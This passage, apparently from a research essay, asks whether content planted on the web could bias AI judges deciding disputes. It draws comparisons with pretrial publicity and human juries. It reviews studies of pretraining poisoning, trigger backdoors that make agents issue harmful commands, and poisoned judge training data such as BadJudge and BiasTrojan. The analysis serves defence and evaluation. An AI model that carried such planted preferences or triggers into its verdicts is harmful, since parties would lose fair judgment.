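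Jurors who had read the hostile coverage became more lenient even on juries where everyone had read the same stories, so the shift didn't depend on the presence of jurors who hadn't read them. Ruva and Coy suggest that discussion reminded jurors of the reasonable-doubt standard.

The results are too mixed to predict which way a particular jury will move. The babysitter experiment had only about 16 juries of each kind, and they deliberated for just 25 minutes after watching a 21-minute trial video. Still, neither experiment supports the assumption that a few unexposed jurors will reliably correct the rest.

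### Professional judges

Judges might do better, since they understand why the law excludes some information and have practice in setting it aside. Courts usually presume that judges can do this. Wistrich, a federal magistrate judge, and the law professors Guthrie and Rachlinski tested this presumption on 265 sitting judges at training conferences. Each judge read several invented cases. For each case, some judges saw only the proper evidence, while others also saw information they were not supposed to use.

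| Information to ignore | Decision | Judges who did not see it | Judges who had to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's demand for $175,000 in settlement talks | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Plaintiff's demand for $10 million in settlement talks | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Plaintiff's private conversation with a lawyer | Found for plaintiff | 55.6% | 29.2% |
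| Sexual history of an alleged rape victim | Convicted | 49.1% | 20.0% |
| Plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts that prosecutors had promised not to use | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| Drugs and a gun that police found in a search | Found grounds for the search | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| Confession after police refused to call a lawyer | Convicted | 17.7% | 20.7% |

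The last column leaves out judges who ruled that they could use the information. The differences in the last two rows could easily be due to chance, and the one for the old convictions was only marginally significant. The other differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

The private conversation is the closest of these to a commercial dispute. A consultant claimed that a film studio had promised him a producer credit, but he was recorded admitting to his lawyer that he had never asked for one. Judges who ruled that the law protected the conversation were still much less likely to find for him than judges who never heard about it. They found for him about as rarely as the judges who allowed the recording into evidence, only three of 12 of whom ruled in his favor. Some judges wrote on the questionnaire that they would withdraw from such a case.

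The two successes are harder to explain. Both involved constitutional rights, but Wistrich and colleagues doubt that judges take these more seriously than the privacy of conversations with a lawyer. They suggest that judges may be more careful when a higher court is likely to review the decision closely. Judges may also use simple rules for common situations, such as refusing to approve a search when an officer has only a vague claim to have smelled drugs. Following such a rule limits how much a judge can be influenced by what the police found.

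The judges' success may also be less complete than it appears. They clearly resisted a large influence, but the search experiment could easily have missed a small one, because it had about an 87% chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points and only about a 21% chance of detecting a difference of 10.

These were short written cases with no real parties, and judges might try harder when somebody's liberty or money is at stake. The forbidden information was also unusually convincing, so judges might find it easier to ignore a rumour. But in an earlier experiment by Landsman and Rakos (1994), evidence that judges had been told to ignore also influenced them, about as much as it influenced ordinary adults. Experience and legal training do not seem to be enough to prevent this influence.

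### Keeping the information away

Kramer and colleagues thought that a change of venue and a change of venire, which brings in jurors from somewhere else, were the most expensive remedies and probably the most effective. Their experiment tested neither, but there is good reason to agree with them, because a successful change of venue would give a court a jury like the comparison group in most of these experiments, which had not read about the case.

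Jurors who have not seen the publicity don't have to notice a bias from it, want to correct it, or work out how large a correction to make. They also have no earlier impression to distort the evidence as they hear it. Ruva and Coy also conclude that remedies that reduce exposure have the most potential.

A change of venue helps only if the trial moves far enough to escape the local coverage. Irvin's lawyers got one, but only to the next county, where people read the same newspapers. When coverage is national, there may be nowhere suitable, and the University of South Florida says judges rarely grant such requests.

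Moving a trial doesn't shield a judge who decides the case alone from information that comes up in the course of the work. Wistrich and colleagues recommend that one judge handle settlement talks and another decide the case. The second judge has to spend time learning the case, but never hears what the parties offered to accept. They also favour jury trials, because a judge can exclude evidence before jurors hear it but has to look at it to make the ruling.

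They also recommend guidelines for damages that are hard to calculate, such as compensation for pain. Guidelines limit how far a judge's bias can move the result, though they do not make the judge less biased. In the sentencing case, the forbidden facts led some judges to choose a longer sentence, but once those judges had rejected the prosecution's request, the guidelines capped the sentence at 97 months, 19 months above the minimum.

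## Whether planted preferences survive further training

A language model that has learned from planted web content goes through post-training before it is used as a judge. People who think planting content works and people who think it mostly fails disagree about how much of a planted preference survives post-training, and the experiments so far conflict.

### Three pairs of brands

The study of planted web comments, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, also includes a training experiment. Graf and colleagues chose three pairs of rival companies: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions with answers that favoured the first company on grounds such as reliability or cost. They mixed 40 of these into ordinary web text and kept 20 for testing.

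They then trained models from scratch in five sizes, ranging from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. They applied only the first part of post-training, in which the models learned to imitate example answers covering safety and everyday chat.

As described earlier, the test exchanges the names in an answer and compares the two probabilities. For Citroën and Renault, the comparison might be:

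*d* = log P("Citroën is more reliable than Renault") − log P("Renault is more reliable than Citroën")

The score is the share of test questions for which *d* is above zero, meaning the model assigns a higher probability to the planted preference. A model with no preference would score about 50%, and the models trained without planted text scored between 51% and 57%. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added at the 0.1% poison rate. Some of the planted text was formatted like a chat, with user and assistant labels, and some had no labels.

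| Parameters | Chat labels: before post-training | Chat labels: after | No labels: before post-training | No labels: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | +17.7 | +9.0 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | +19.4 | +7.7 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | +19.6 | +2.0 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | +17.4 | +0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | +18.2 | −0.3 |

Before post-training, the planted text worked about equally well at every model size. Afterwards, the smallest model kept 40% of the effect of the chat-style text and the largest kept 14%. Text without labels, which is the most like an ordinary web page, had almost no remaining effect in the two largest models. A third format, with "Q" and "A" labels, had a remaining effect of 2.2 points in the model with 1.3 billion parameters. This experiment is the best evidence that planting fails, because it measured opinions about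 real companies and used the kind of fluent text that gets through filters.

The larger models kept less of the planted preference after post-training, even though they had read more planted text. Graf and colleagues gave each model about 40 tokens of training text per parameter, so at a fixed poison rate the largest model read 20 times as much planted text as the smallest. A fairer comparison is between the smallest model at the 0.1% rate, which read about 2.6 million planted tokens, and the largest at 0.01%, which read about 5.2 million. Before post-training, the effect was nearly the same in both, at 18.6 and 18.7 points. After post-training, it was 7.4 points in the smallest model and 3.3 in the largest.

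Planting more text would not have preserved much more of the preference. In the largest model, the measured preference left by chat-style text was 2.3 points at the lowest poison rate, 3.3 at the middle rate and 2.6 at the highest, which used a hundred times as much planted text as the lowest. With only 60 test questions across the three pairs of brands, differences this small could easily be due to chance, and it is unclear whether the largest model kept any preference.

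However, the test may exaggerate the loss. Graf and colleagues questioned each model in the format of the planted text before post-training and in a chat format afterwards, so some of the drop may come from the change in format. Questioning the post-trained models in the original format would show how much. The format changed for models of every size, so this explains the difference between large and small models only if large models tie a preference more closely to the format in which they learned it.

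The score also doesn't measure how strongly a model prefers one answer. Suppose a model gives the Renault answer three times the probability of the Citroën one, and planted text reduces this to 1.2 times. The Renault answer is still ahead, so the score doesn't change, even though the odds have moved by a factor of 2.5. In the earlier calculation, lowering the contractor's odds by a factor of only 1.5 was enough to turn a win into a tie. But a tiny change that puts Citroën just ahead counts as a full win.

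### Experiments in which the effect lasted

An older experiment tested this and had a different result. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them planted. Post-training included both imitation training and preference training, which teaches a model to prefer the better of two answers.

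One of their attacks planted 50 preferences between products, such as HP printers over Epson, and 50 factual errors, such as the claim that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. After both stages, the poisoned models still chose the planted option more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. The team found no clear relationship between this effect and model size.

The amount of planted text does not explain why these preferences lasted. If the planted text was split equally among the 100 comparisons, each got about 1 million tokens. Graf and colleagues' largest model was trained on about 52 million tokens for a single pair of brands, at the same poison rate, and kept very little of the preference.

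Zhang, Rando and colleagues also tried to plant a trigger that would make models comply with harmful requests. That attack did not measurably survive post-training, while a trigger that made models produce gibberish survived even when planted text was only 0.001% of the total. Post-training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, but it doesn't teach them how to handle strange strings. This suggests that post-training mostly removes what it deals with directly. If so, a planted preference about a roofing contractor would probably survive, since no post-training example mentions the contractor. But the team warned that its models, trained on about 5% of the text in a full run, may have been too weak to learn the harmful behaviour properly.

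In the newest experiment, reported in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a planted behaviour became stronger in larger models. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, again on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% planted, then used all three parts of post-training to turn them into agents that operate a computer. The planted text taught the models to issue a particular harmful command whenever a trigger appeared. The more effective of the two triggers was an ordinary file path containing a certain company's name.

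The researchers gave each finished model 32 attempts at every test request and counted a success if the command appeared at least once. The success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. The largest model's rate was 92.0% after imitation, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after training with rewards, so the later stages removed almost none of the behaviour. The behaviour also appeared with file paths that were not in the planted text. Models trained without planted text never issued the command.

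The 92.7% figure came from documents that stated the rule in passing, written as manuals, forum answers or similar texts. Planted conversations that showed an assistant following the rule reached only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns from conversations a pattern of reply that later training can overwrite, whereas it treats what it learns from documents as fact and can apply it in new situations.

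This seems to contradict the brand experiment, where text without labels had the least lasting effect on large models. The variety of the planted text may matter more than its labels. Graf and colleagues' unlabelled text still consisted of questions and answers, with only 40 examples for each pair of brands, while Hu and colleagues' documents covered 10,000 topics in 50 styles. A firm's article accusing a contractor would be ordinary prose, but one firm is unlikely to produce that much variety.

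Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, measured models' choices instead of the probability of words. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on text that included about 1% artificial documents describing how AI systems behave, then had the models choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of invented situations. Before post-training, a model trained without the artificial documents chose the bad action 45% of the time. The rate was 9% for a model trained with documents about well-behaved AI and 51% for one trained with documents about badly behaved AI.

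The effect of the good documents lasted. After post-training on 2.15 million example conversations, followed by preference training, the model trained on them chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model without them. Both models had a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless. The effect of the bad documents reversed, and the model trained on them now behaved better than the model without them. Tice and colleagues think that training on documents about bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

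The post-training included 150,000 safety examples, which pushed against bad behaviour and in the same direction as the good documents. Those examples would not push a model for or against a roofing contractor, so this result does not show that praise of a firm outlasts smears. The artificial documents also came to about 5.5 billion tokens, far more than any firm could get into a developer's data.

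Post-training doesn't seem to remove the unplanted biases that models pick up from the web. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) traced human-like reasoning errors and found that they came mainly from pretraining, with later training and chance playing smaller roles. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) followed a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through its training. The share of its results that showed a bias rose from 35.8% after supervised finetuning to 46.2% after preference training and 51.5% after reinforcement learning. Most of the increase was in biases the paper classes as shallow, while those it classes as deep stayed close to their pretraining level. These biases probably come from patterns repeated across a huge amount of text, so they show that pretraining can have lasting effects, but not that a small planting campaign can.

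### Why the results may differ

The four experiments with planted text differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Parameters | Planted text | Post-training | Effect afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graf and colleagues | 65 million to 1.3 billion | Preferences between brands | Imitation | Mostly gone in larger models |
| Zhang, Rando and colleagues | 604 million to 7 billion | Preferences and false facts | Imitation, preference training | Remained, with no clear trend by size |
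| Hu and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion | A fixed response to a trigger | Imitation, preference training, rewards | Remained, stronger in larger models |
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Descriptions of AI behaviour | Imitation, preference training | Good documents lasted, bad ones reversed |

Model size alone can't explain the conflict, because the studies tested overlapping ranges of model size and still disagree. In the brand experiment, nearly all of the decline happened between 65 million and 709 million parameters, and the effect of chat-style text was slightly larger at 1.3 billion than at 709 million. Extending that trend to commercial models, which are hundreds of times larger, would be risky. Larger models may learn more from the same post-training examples. If so, the result in a very large model would depend on what those examples teach.

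The type of attack probably matters more. As noted earlier, no other text teaches a model what to do when it meets a trigger, and that applies here too. Many ordinary chat questions resemble a choice between two brands, so learning to answer them may weaken a brand preference even if the examples never mention Citroën. An accusation that a contractor abandons jobs falls in between. It is a factual claim that few other texts compete with, but using it in a verdict takes more than repeating a fixed response. Hu and colleagues say it is an open question whether behaviour that is more than a memorised string would last as well.

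Their measure also makes an effect look large. If a model issues the command with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in 32 attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)³²

The 92.7% result could mean that the model misbehaves on only about one attempt in twelve, since a *p* of 8% per attempt gives 93% on this measure. The measure suits an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but a party usually gets one verdict from an AI judge, so the rate for a single attempt is the one that matters there.

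The number of post-training stages does not explain the conflict, because the brand experiment had the fewest stages and lost the most. Later stages can even strengthen a bias. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, asked models to rate how persuasive one-sentence claims were and compared the scores for each false claim and its true negation. The models were supposed to judge only the argument, and neither sentence offered any evidence, so both deserved a low score. For the model Tulu 3, the true statement's average advantage under one prompt rose from 2.44 points after imitation to 3.29 after preference training, then fell to 3.14 after training with rewards.

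Timing may also matter. In the experiments on brands, triggers and the 2024 preferences, the planted text was spread through pretraining. Tice and colleagues found that good documents added only in the last 1% of training before post-training worked almost as well as documents added throughout. The finished models chose the bad action 15.2% of the time with the late documents and 13.2% with documents throughout. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) found that the text at the end of pretraining also affects how much later training erodes. In a model of 1 billion parameters, preference training reduced safe behaviour by 25.3 points on average if pretraining had ended with web text, but by 10.5 points if it had ended with safety material.

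These findings may explain why the scripted Chinese news articles that a model was trained on at the end of pretraining still affected its answers after post-training. An outsider can't choose when a model is trained on an article, but a late stage such as Olmo 3's midtraining may include it. Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how such a stage affects planted text.

### Corrupting a judge's own training examples

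Some attacks skip pretraining and corrupt the examples that teach a model to judge. *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to score answers from 1 to 5, after altering some of the training examples so that the model would link a hidden signal to the top score. The model then scored answers from a second model, which included the signal in every answer. The table gives the results when the signal was a rare word.

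| What the attacker controls in the judge's training examples | Average score without the attack | Average score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the text of examples that already have top scores | 1.31 | 2.33 |
| The text and the scores | 1.35 | 2.96 |
| The text, the scores and which examples to alter | 1.51 | 4.90 |

Tong and colleagues call the weakest of these attacks "web poisoning", because an attacker could publish good answers and hope that somebody collects them and scores them highly. The attack did not raise scores when it used subtler signals, based on writing style or sentence structure.

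Further training on clean examples weakened the strongest attack but did not remove its effect. The share of answers that got the top score fell from 93.8% to 6.25%, but the average score was still 2.79, well above the 1.51 the answers got from an unaltered judge. Counting only top scores would have missed most of the remaining bias. Averaging the judge's weights with those of a second judge worked better, lowering the average score to 1.62.

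*BiasTrojan*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, found that a few hundred biased training examples were enough to distort the judgments of six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The distortion spread to other kinds of question and persisted through what the paper calls "massive continual post-training". The examples taught general habits, such as deferring to authority or to the majority, which the paper traces to patterns already common in pretraining text. This bias lasted longer than the one in *BadJudge*, possibly because it strengthened existing habits, while *BadJudge* used an arbitrary signal.

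Both attacks need more access than seeding does. A developer usually gets a judge's training examples from its staff, paid annotators, other models or published collections. The building firm can publish an accusation on the web but can't make a developer turn that page into a scored example. Neither study planted a prejudice against a named party, so they show how fragile a judge's training can be, but not that a web article could exploit it.

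Web text can still reach this stage indirectly. Developers build some training examples from web pages and public forums, and some datasets include votes that anyone can cast. Web text can also have an effect through reward models, which score another model's answers during post-training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models keep biases from their pretrained base models. With more training, the differences between reward models with different base models narrowed but did not disappear.

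A preference learned from the web could influence post-training by affecting which answers a reward model favours, but only if the subject came up in the answers being scored. Cars or vaccines could plausibly come up, but a local roofing contractor hardly ever would.

### Measuring verdicts in larger models

Settling the disagreement would require repeating the brand experiment on much larger models and measuring verdicts as well as word probabilities. Zahraei and colleagues showed how to measure the effect on a judge. They invented a scientist, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,002 documents praising him, and asked it to rate the persuasiveness of arguments about him. Under some prompts, its ratings of bare praise rose by about 1.2 points on average on a seven-point scale, and its ratings of strong arguments against him fell by about as much. Training on 836 critical documents had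 the opposite effect. Because the scientist doesn't exist, the model can't have been relying on true background knowledge.

But the model read the documents dozens or hundreds of times, after its ordinary pretraining, and had no further post-training afterwards. Nobody has yet mixed a small proportion of such documents into the pretraining data, applied all the usual later stages, and tested the model's ratings and decisions after each one. That experiment should include obscure names as well as famous ones, because nobody has tested the contractor's situation directly. *Layer of Truth* found that false text shifted models' answers more on common, concrete facts than on specialised ones, so obscure subjects may not be easier to influence.

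Cost is the main obstacle to testing whether planted preferences survive further training. Each 6.9-billion-parameter model in Tice and colleagues' study took about 20,000 hours on H100s, a high-end AI chip, and commercial models are far larger. Developers could run the test more cheaply because they are training such models anyway. Zhang, Rando and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers plant harmless test patterns in their own large training runs and check which ones survive. The pattern could be a preference between two invented roofing firms. If the finished model treated the two firms alike, both in its word probabilities and in its verdicts on matched disputes, that would be strong evidence that post-training removes a preference planted at that dose. If the word probabilities were equal but one firm kept losing the disputes, the brand experiment's reassuring result would be misleading,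 because it measured word probabilities rather than verdicts.

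## Whether a learned opinion changes the verdict when there is a record

Even if a prejudice against the roofing contractor survives post-training, the AI judge will have a record to consult when it decides. People who think seeding mostly fails expect a decent record to outweigh a faint association. Recent experiments support this expectation when the record plainly answers the question, but support it much less when the judge has to weigh conflicting evidence.

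### When a document contradicts what a model learned

The simplest test gives a model a false statement and then asks a question about it. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 450 factual questions, such as who directed a certain film. Each question followed a sentence naming the wrong person. Four models repeated the wrong name at least 94% of the time, even for famous facts. The fifth, Llama 4 Maverick, did so for 95% of obscure facts and 72% of famous ones. But the models could answer only 40% to 62% of the questions without help, so repeating the wrong name often didn't mean giving up a belief.

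The models resisted the wrong name more if they had answered the question earlier in the conversation. GPT-5.5 switched to it for 95% of obscure facts but only 71% of famous ones when it had already answered. An AI judge that goes straight from the record to a verdict has no earlier answer to stick to, but a tool that writes an analysis before its decision may have one.

The instructions in the prompt mattered most. Models told to use only the document followed it essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the same document 6% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%. This is reassuring, since an institution would tell an AI judge to decide from the record.

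Models used as judges have followed the text they are given less closely. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answer in an answer key with a wrong one, then asked 13 models only to check whether answers matched the key. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mostly because it rejected answers that matched the altered key. The loss nearly disappeared when the altered key agreed with what the judge already believed, so the models could do the task, but their own knowledge overrode the key.

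Newer models may largely avoid this problem. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points. A version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering lost 13.8 points on the science questions, compared with 49.3 for the version that doesn't. But a firmer instruction to follow the key only reduced GPT-4o's loss from 48.7 points to 34.1.

Small changes to a prompt can also affect whether a model relies on what it learned or on what the prompt says. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Larger models tended to keep the answer they had learned, though rewording the question could change how often a model did so by 80 percentage points or more. A fluent passage elaborating the false claim made every model more likely to accept it, which suggests that a well-argued record should help a judge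 set aside a learned opinion. Unrelated text between the claim and the question raised one model's use of the claim from 29% to 93% and lowered other models' use by up to 39 points. The record of a building dispute contains many pages that don't bear on the main question, and they could have similar effects.

In all three studies, well-known facts or names were generally harder to override, though some of the models Fouilhé and colleagues tested showed no such pattern. This is a problem for the view that seeding works. Obscure contractors may be the easiest targets, but what a model has learned about them may also be the easiest for a record to override.

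These experiments are much simpler than a trial. Each document states the answer outright, and the model only has to repeat it or compare it with another answer. A trial record rarely contradicts a party's reputation so directly. It may contain a site diary, some unpaid invoices and two accounts of why work stopped in March, and the judge has to decide which account to believe.

### Disputes

Some evidence suggests that models rely mainly on the text of a legal case even when they recognise it. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested whether models could choose the correct holding, the legal conclusion a court's decision stands for. The strongest models could often do this from a case's citation alone, yet hiding the names and citations in the full task reduced accuracy by only 0.5 to 5.7 points. These figures are averages over many cases, however, so a prejudice against one party could leave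 them almost unchanged.

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models directly for prejudice. They took the facts of 1,100 Chinese criminal cases, changed one legally irrelevant detail at a time, such as the defendant's wealth or the level of the court, and asked each model for a sentence. With settings that minimise randomness, changing a detail altered the sentence in more than 15% of cases on average. Of the 15 models tested with these settings, 14 had more statistically significant biases than chance would explain.

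The biases tended to match those that earlier studies had found in human courts. For example, where a defendant's sex affected the sentence, women generally received shorter ones. Models whose sentences were closer to those the courts had actually given also had more biases, which suggests that they had learned the courts' prejudices along with their sentencing habits. So an association from training can influence a decision even when the model has the facts of a real case.

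But it is hard to say how much this matters. A count of significant biases doesn't show how large they are. The models were also poor at the task, and their sentences differed from the real ones by more than five years on average. Most were small or medium-sized models that don't reason before answering. A model has also read far more about men, women, wealth and crime than about a roofer, who is covered in perhaps a few articles.

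Reputation is closer to what a building firm would try to plant. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, gave five models an employment discrimination case, varying only the defendant company's prestige. The table shows the average compensation each model awarded to the employees.

| Model | Ordinary company | Prestigious company | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
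| ChatGPT 5 Instant | $12.5 million | $24.8 million | 2.0 |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | $13.9 million | $21.8 million | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $11.9 million | $25.1 million | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $8.5 million | $17.2 million | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $24.3 million | $74.5 million | 3.1 |

Liu's benchmark for human decisions was a ratio of three, so most of the models were less affected than people. Each average comes from only ten answers, and one of Gemini's awards against the prestigious company was $325 million. The other nine average about $47 million, roughly twice the figure for the ordinary company. A larger award against a prestigious company may also reflect an assumption that the company is richer and needs a larger penalty to change its behaviour, rather than prejudice.

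Status had less effect in Liu's other cases. For stealing from patients, three of the four models that answered gave a doctor and a receptionist sentences within about three months of each other, while DeepSeek gave the doctor about 13 months more. An expert witness's university made little difference to how likely the models were to recommend a death sentence. Perhaps reputation has more room to affect an open-ended sum of money than a sentence of a few years.

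Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, studied simulated jurors with JuryBench, a benchmark of 500 invented criminal cases designed to be contestable. Twenty models each played 12 jurors with different backgrounds and politics, producing 432,000 decisions. Adding a courtroom statement by the defendant left 68% to 86% of verdicts unchanged, depending on the model. In 15 of the 20 models, the statement made verdicts slightly harsher on average.

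Wu compares this with human jurors who make up their minds early. The comparison is loose, because Wu measured the difference between decisions with and without the statement, not whether a model changed its mind after hearing it. The juror's assigned outlook affected its decisions even though the evidence was the same, which is more relevant to seeding. Conservative jurors were harsher than liberal ones, and most models responded more to a statement from a defendant whose background suited the juror's politics. But the prompt told each model what kind of juror to be, and a model that acts out an opinion on request may not act on one it absorbed in training.

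### Candidates

In hiring, researchers can change the name on an application and keep everything else the same. The name adds no information about the applicant's work, so any systematic difference in the model's judgments must come from what it associates with the name.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles that were identical except for the name, which was common among Black Americans in one and among white Americans in the other. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, approved applicants with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the newer models significantly favoured white-sounding names, and several favoured Black-sounding ones, by up to 3.01 points (Llama-3.1-8B). GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap. Gao and colleagues think that changes in post-training explain the reversal. If so, developers can greatly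 change how a model responds to a name, at least when they know about the prejudice.

A small average gap can hide many changed decisions. Llama-3.1-8B treated the two applicants differently in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total, but most of those differences went in opposite directions and cancelled out in the average. That does not help an applicant whom the model rejects because of a name.

The results of other name experiments also depend on what they measure. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested 80 versions of each résumé with different Indian names and found no overall effect on scores, though there were signs of one for particular combinations of model and job. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a woman's name made a model more likely to hire the candidate but lowered the pay it recommended. In *Bias in the Tails* (2026), changing the name altered how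 favourably models summarised the same résumé, without consistently helping any group. A summary can therefore pass on a bias that an audit of average scores would miss, and this could affect a human arbitrator who relies on an AI's summary of a dispute.

A model mostly associates personal names with groups. Universities have reputations of their own, so they are a better comparison for a firm. *Prestige over merit* (2025) had a model review identical scientific manuscripts with the authors' identities shown or hidden. Showing the identities reduced recommendations to reject by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rejection rate. Manuscripts from less prestigious institutions received lower quality scores in every field. The model had the whole manuscript, but judging quality leaves a lot of room for discretion.

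### Products

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked three commercial models to recommend a skincare product from a list of ten, one from a real brand and nine from invented brands. When all ten had the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients, the models chose the real brand in all 670 trials.

Even a slight preference for a familiar name will make a model choose it every time if the model must choose one product and has nothing else to go on. Chu and Hou measured the strength of this preference by improving an invented competitor. When the competitor was clearly better, the models chose the real brand only 1.7% to 4.6% of the time. They estimated that the competitor would be chosen half the time if its average rating were 0.075 stars higher than the real brand's.

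This fits the odds formula, in which a prior opinion decides only close cases. But the models differed. With the smallest rating advantage in the test, the invented brand beat the real one 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini but only 22% with Claude Sonnet.

The real brands' reputations come from years of reviews and advertising, and may be deserved. A planted reputation would probably be weaker, though an obscure firm might need only a small advantage to beat another obscure firm when the two are otherwise tied. Star ratings are also easier to compare than the two sides of a building dispute. A rating of 4.4 is higher than 4.3 whatever opinion of the brand a model has learned, but a model can interpret a gap in a site diary in more than one way.

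### Claims about authority and majority opinion

A planted campaign may try to make an accusation look authoritative or widely shared. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, used the JudgeBiasBench benchmark to test how judges respond to such cues. A judge first chose between two answers, one of which people had rated better. For the authority test, the researchers rewrote the worse answer to include citations or references and removed them from the better one. For the majority test, they left the answers alone and added a statement that most people preferred the worse one. The table shows how often a correct verdict became wrong.

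| Judge | Authority cue | Majority cue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1% | 19.5% |
| o4-mini | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 5.8% | 22.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.6% | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.9% | 31.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 28.2% | 43.6% |

The first four are the strongest general-purpose models in the study, but all date from 2025, and newer judges may do better. The percentages also include some ordinary inconsistency. Across all 12 kinds of bias that Zhou and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 correct verdicts to wrong ones and 291 wrong verdicts to correct ones.

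These cues sit in the prompt, so the results are only indirect evidence about training. They show that a judge capable of choosing the better answer may abandon it because of a claim about what other people think, but not that a model would do so after reading the same claim among billions of web pages. A cue in the prompt is much stronger than a trace in the weights, but it is also easier to counter, since the model can recognise it as irrelevant and the operator can delete it.

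### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have planted publicity about a party in a model's training data and then given the model a full record to judge. The closest is Zahraei and colleagues' experiment with the invented scientist. Training on praise made the model rate strong arguments against him as weaker, much as publicity distorts how jurors read evidence. But the model rated single arguments rather than weighing two sides to reach a verdict.

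A direct test would train two models in the same way, except that the data for one would include articles accusing an invented contractor of abandoning jobs. After normal post-training, both models would judge the same disputes. Some records would favour the contractor weakly and others strongly, and half the prompts would tell the model to disregard anything it knew about the parties from outside the record. That makes eight conditions:

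| | Weak record | Weak record, told to disregard | Strong record | Strong record, told to disregard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training | A | B | C | D |
| Seeded training | E | F | G | H |

The effect of seeding is the difference between E and A on weak records and between G and C on strong ones. To see whether the instruction works, researchers should compare F with B, not just with E, because the instruction may also change how a clean model decides. If each condition used different disputes, they would need about 390 per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the contractor's success rate from 60% to 50%. Giving both models the same disputes would usually reduce that number.

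The three positions on seeding predict different results. The table gives the probability that the seeded model should assign to the contractor being in the right. It uses the figures from the earlier calculation, in which a weak record is worth 1.5 to 1, a strong record is worth 20 to 1, and seeding lowers the prior odds to 2 to 3.

| Position | Weak record | Weak record, told to disregard | Strong record | Strong record, told to disregard |
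|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeding mostly fails | 60% | 60% | 95% | 95% |
| Seeding works | 50% | 50–60% | 93% | 93–95% |
| Models resemble jurors | 44% | about 44% | 72% | about 72% |

If seeding fails, the seeded model gives the same answers as the clean one. If seeding works but the model reads the evidence fairly, only the prior odds change. People who hold this view may disagree on how well an instruction would work, so the table gives a range.

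If models resemble jurors, the seeded model also misreads the evidence, and telling it to disregard what it learned does little. The table again assumes that it reads 1.5 to 1 as 1.2 to 1. A strong record could consist of many such pieces of evidence. It takes about 7.4 of them to reach 20 to 1, and if the model misreads each one in the same way, the total falls to

1.2^7.4 ≈ 3.9

Multiplying by the prior odds of 2 to 3 gives odds of 2.6 to 1, or a probability of 72%. The loss would be much smaller if the strong record rested on one item that is hard to misread, such as a dated photograph of the finished roof.

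On the strong record, all three positions predict that the contractor wins. Researchers who recorded only verdicts could conclude that the evidence had overcome the planted opinion, even if the model had misread most of that evidence. To detect the misreading, they would also need to record the model's probabilities and ask it how strongly each piece of evidence supports either side.

The shopping results fit the second position better than the third, because a tiny difference in ratings was usually enough to outweigh a famous name. But that may only be because star ratings are hard to misread. The test should therefore include disputes that depend on ambiguous evidence, such as an unexplained delay, as well as disputes that a date or a measurement can settle.

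## Whether a model can be told to disregard what it has learned

An institution worried about seeding could prompt its AI judge to decide on the record alone and disregard anything else it knows about the parties. Courts give jurors much the same instruction, with poor results. Models might do better, since those in Jeripity Venkata's experiment almost always obeyed an instruction to use only the supplied document. But that document stated the answer. When the record doesn't settle which of two accounts of a delay to believe, the instruction must keep a contractor's reputation from influencing the judge's decision.

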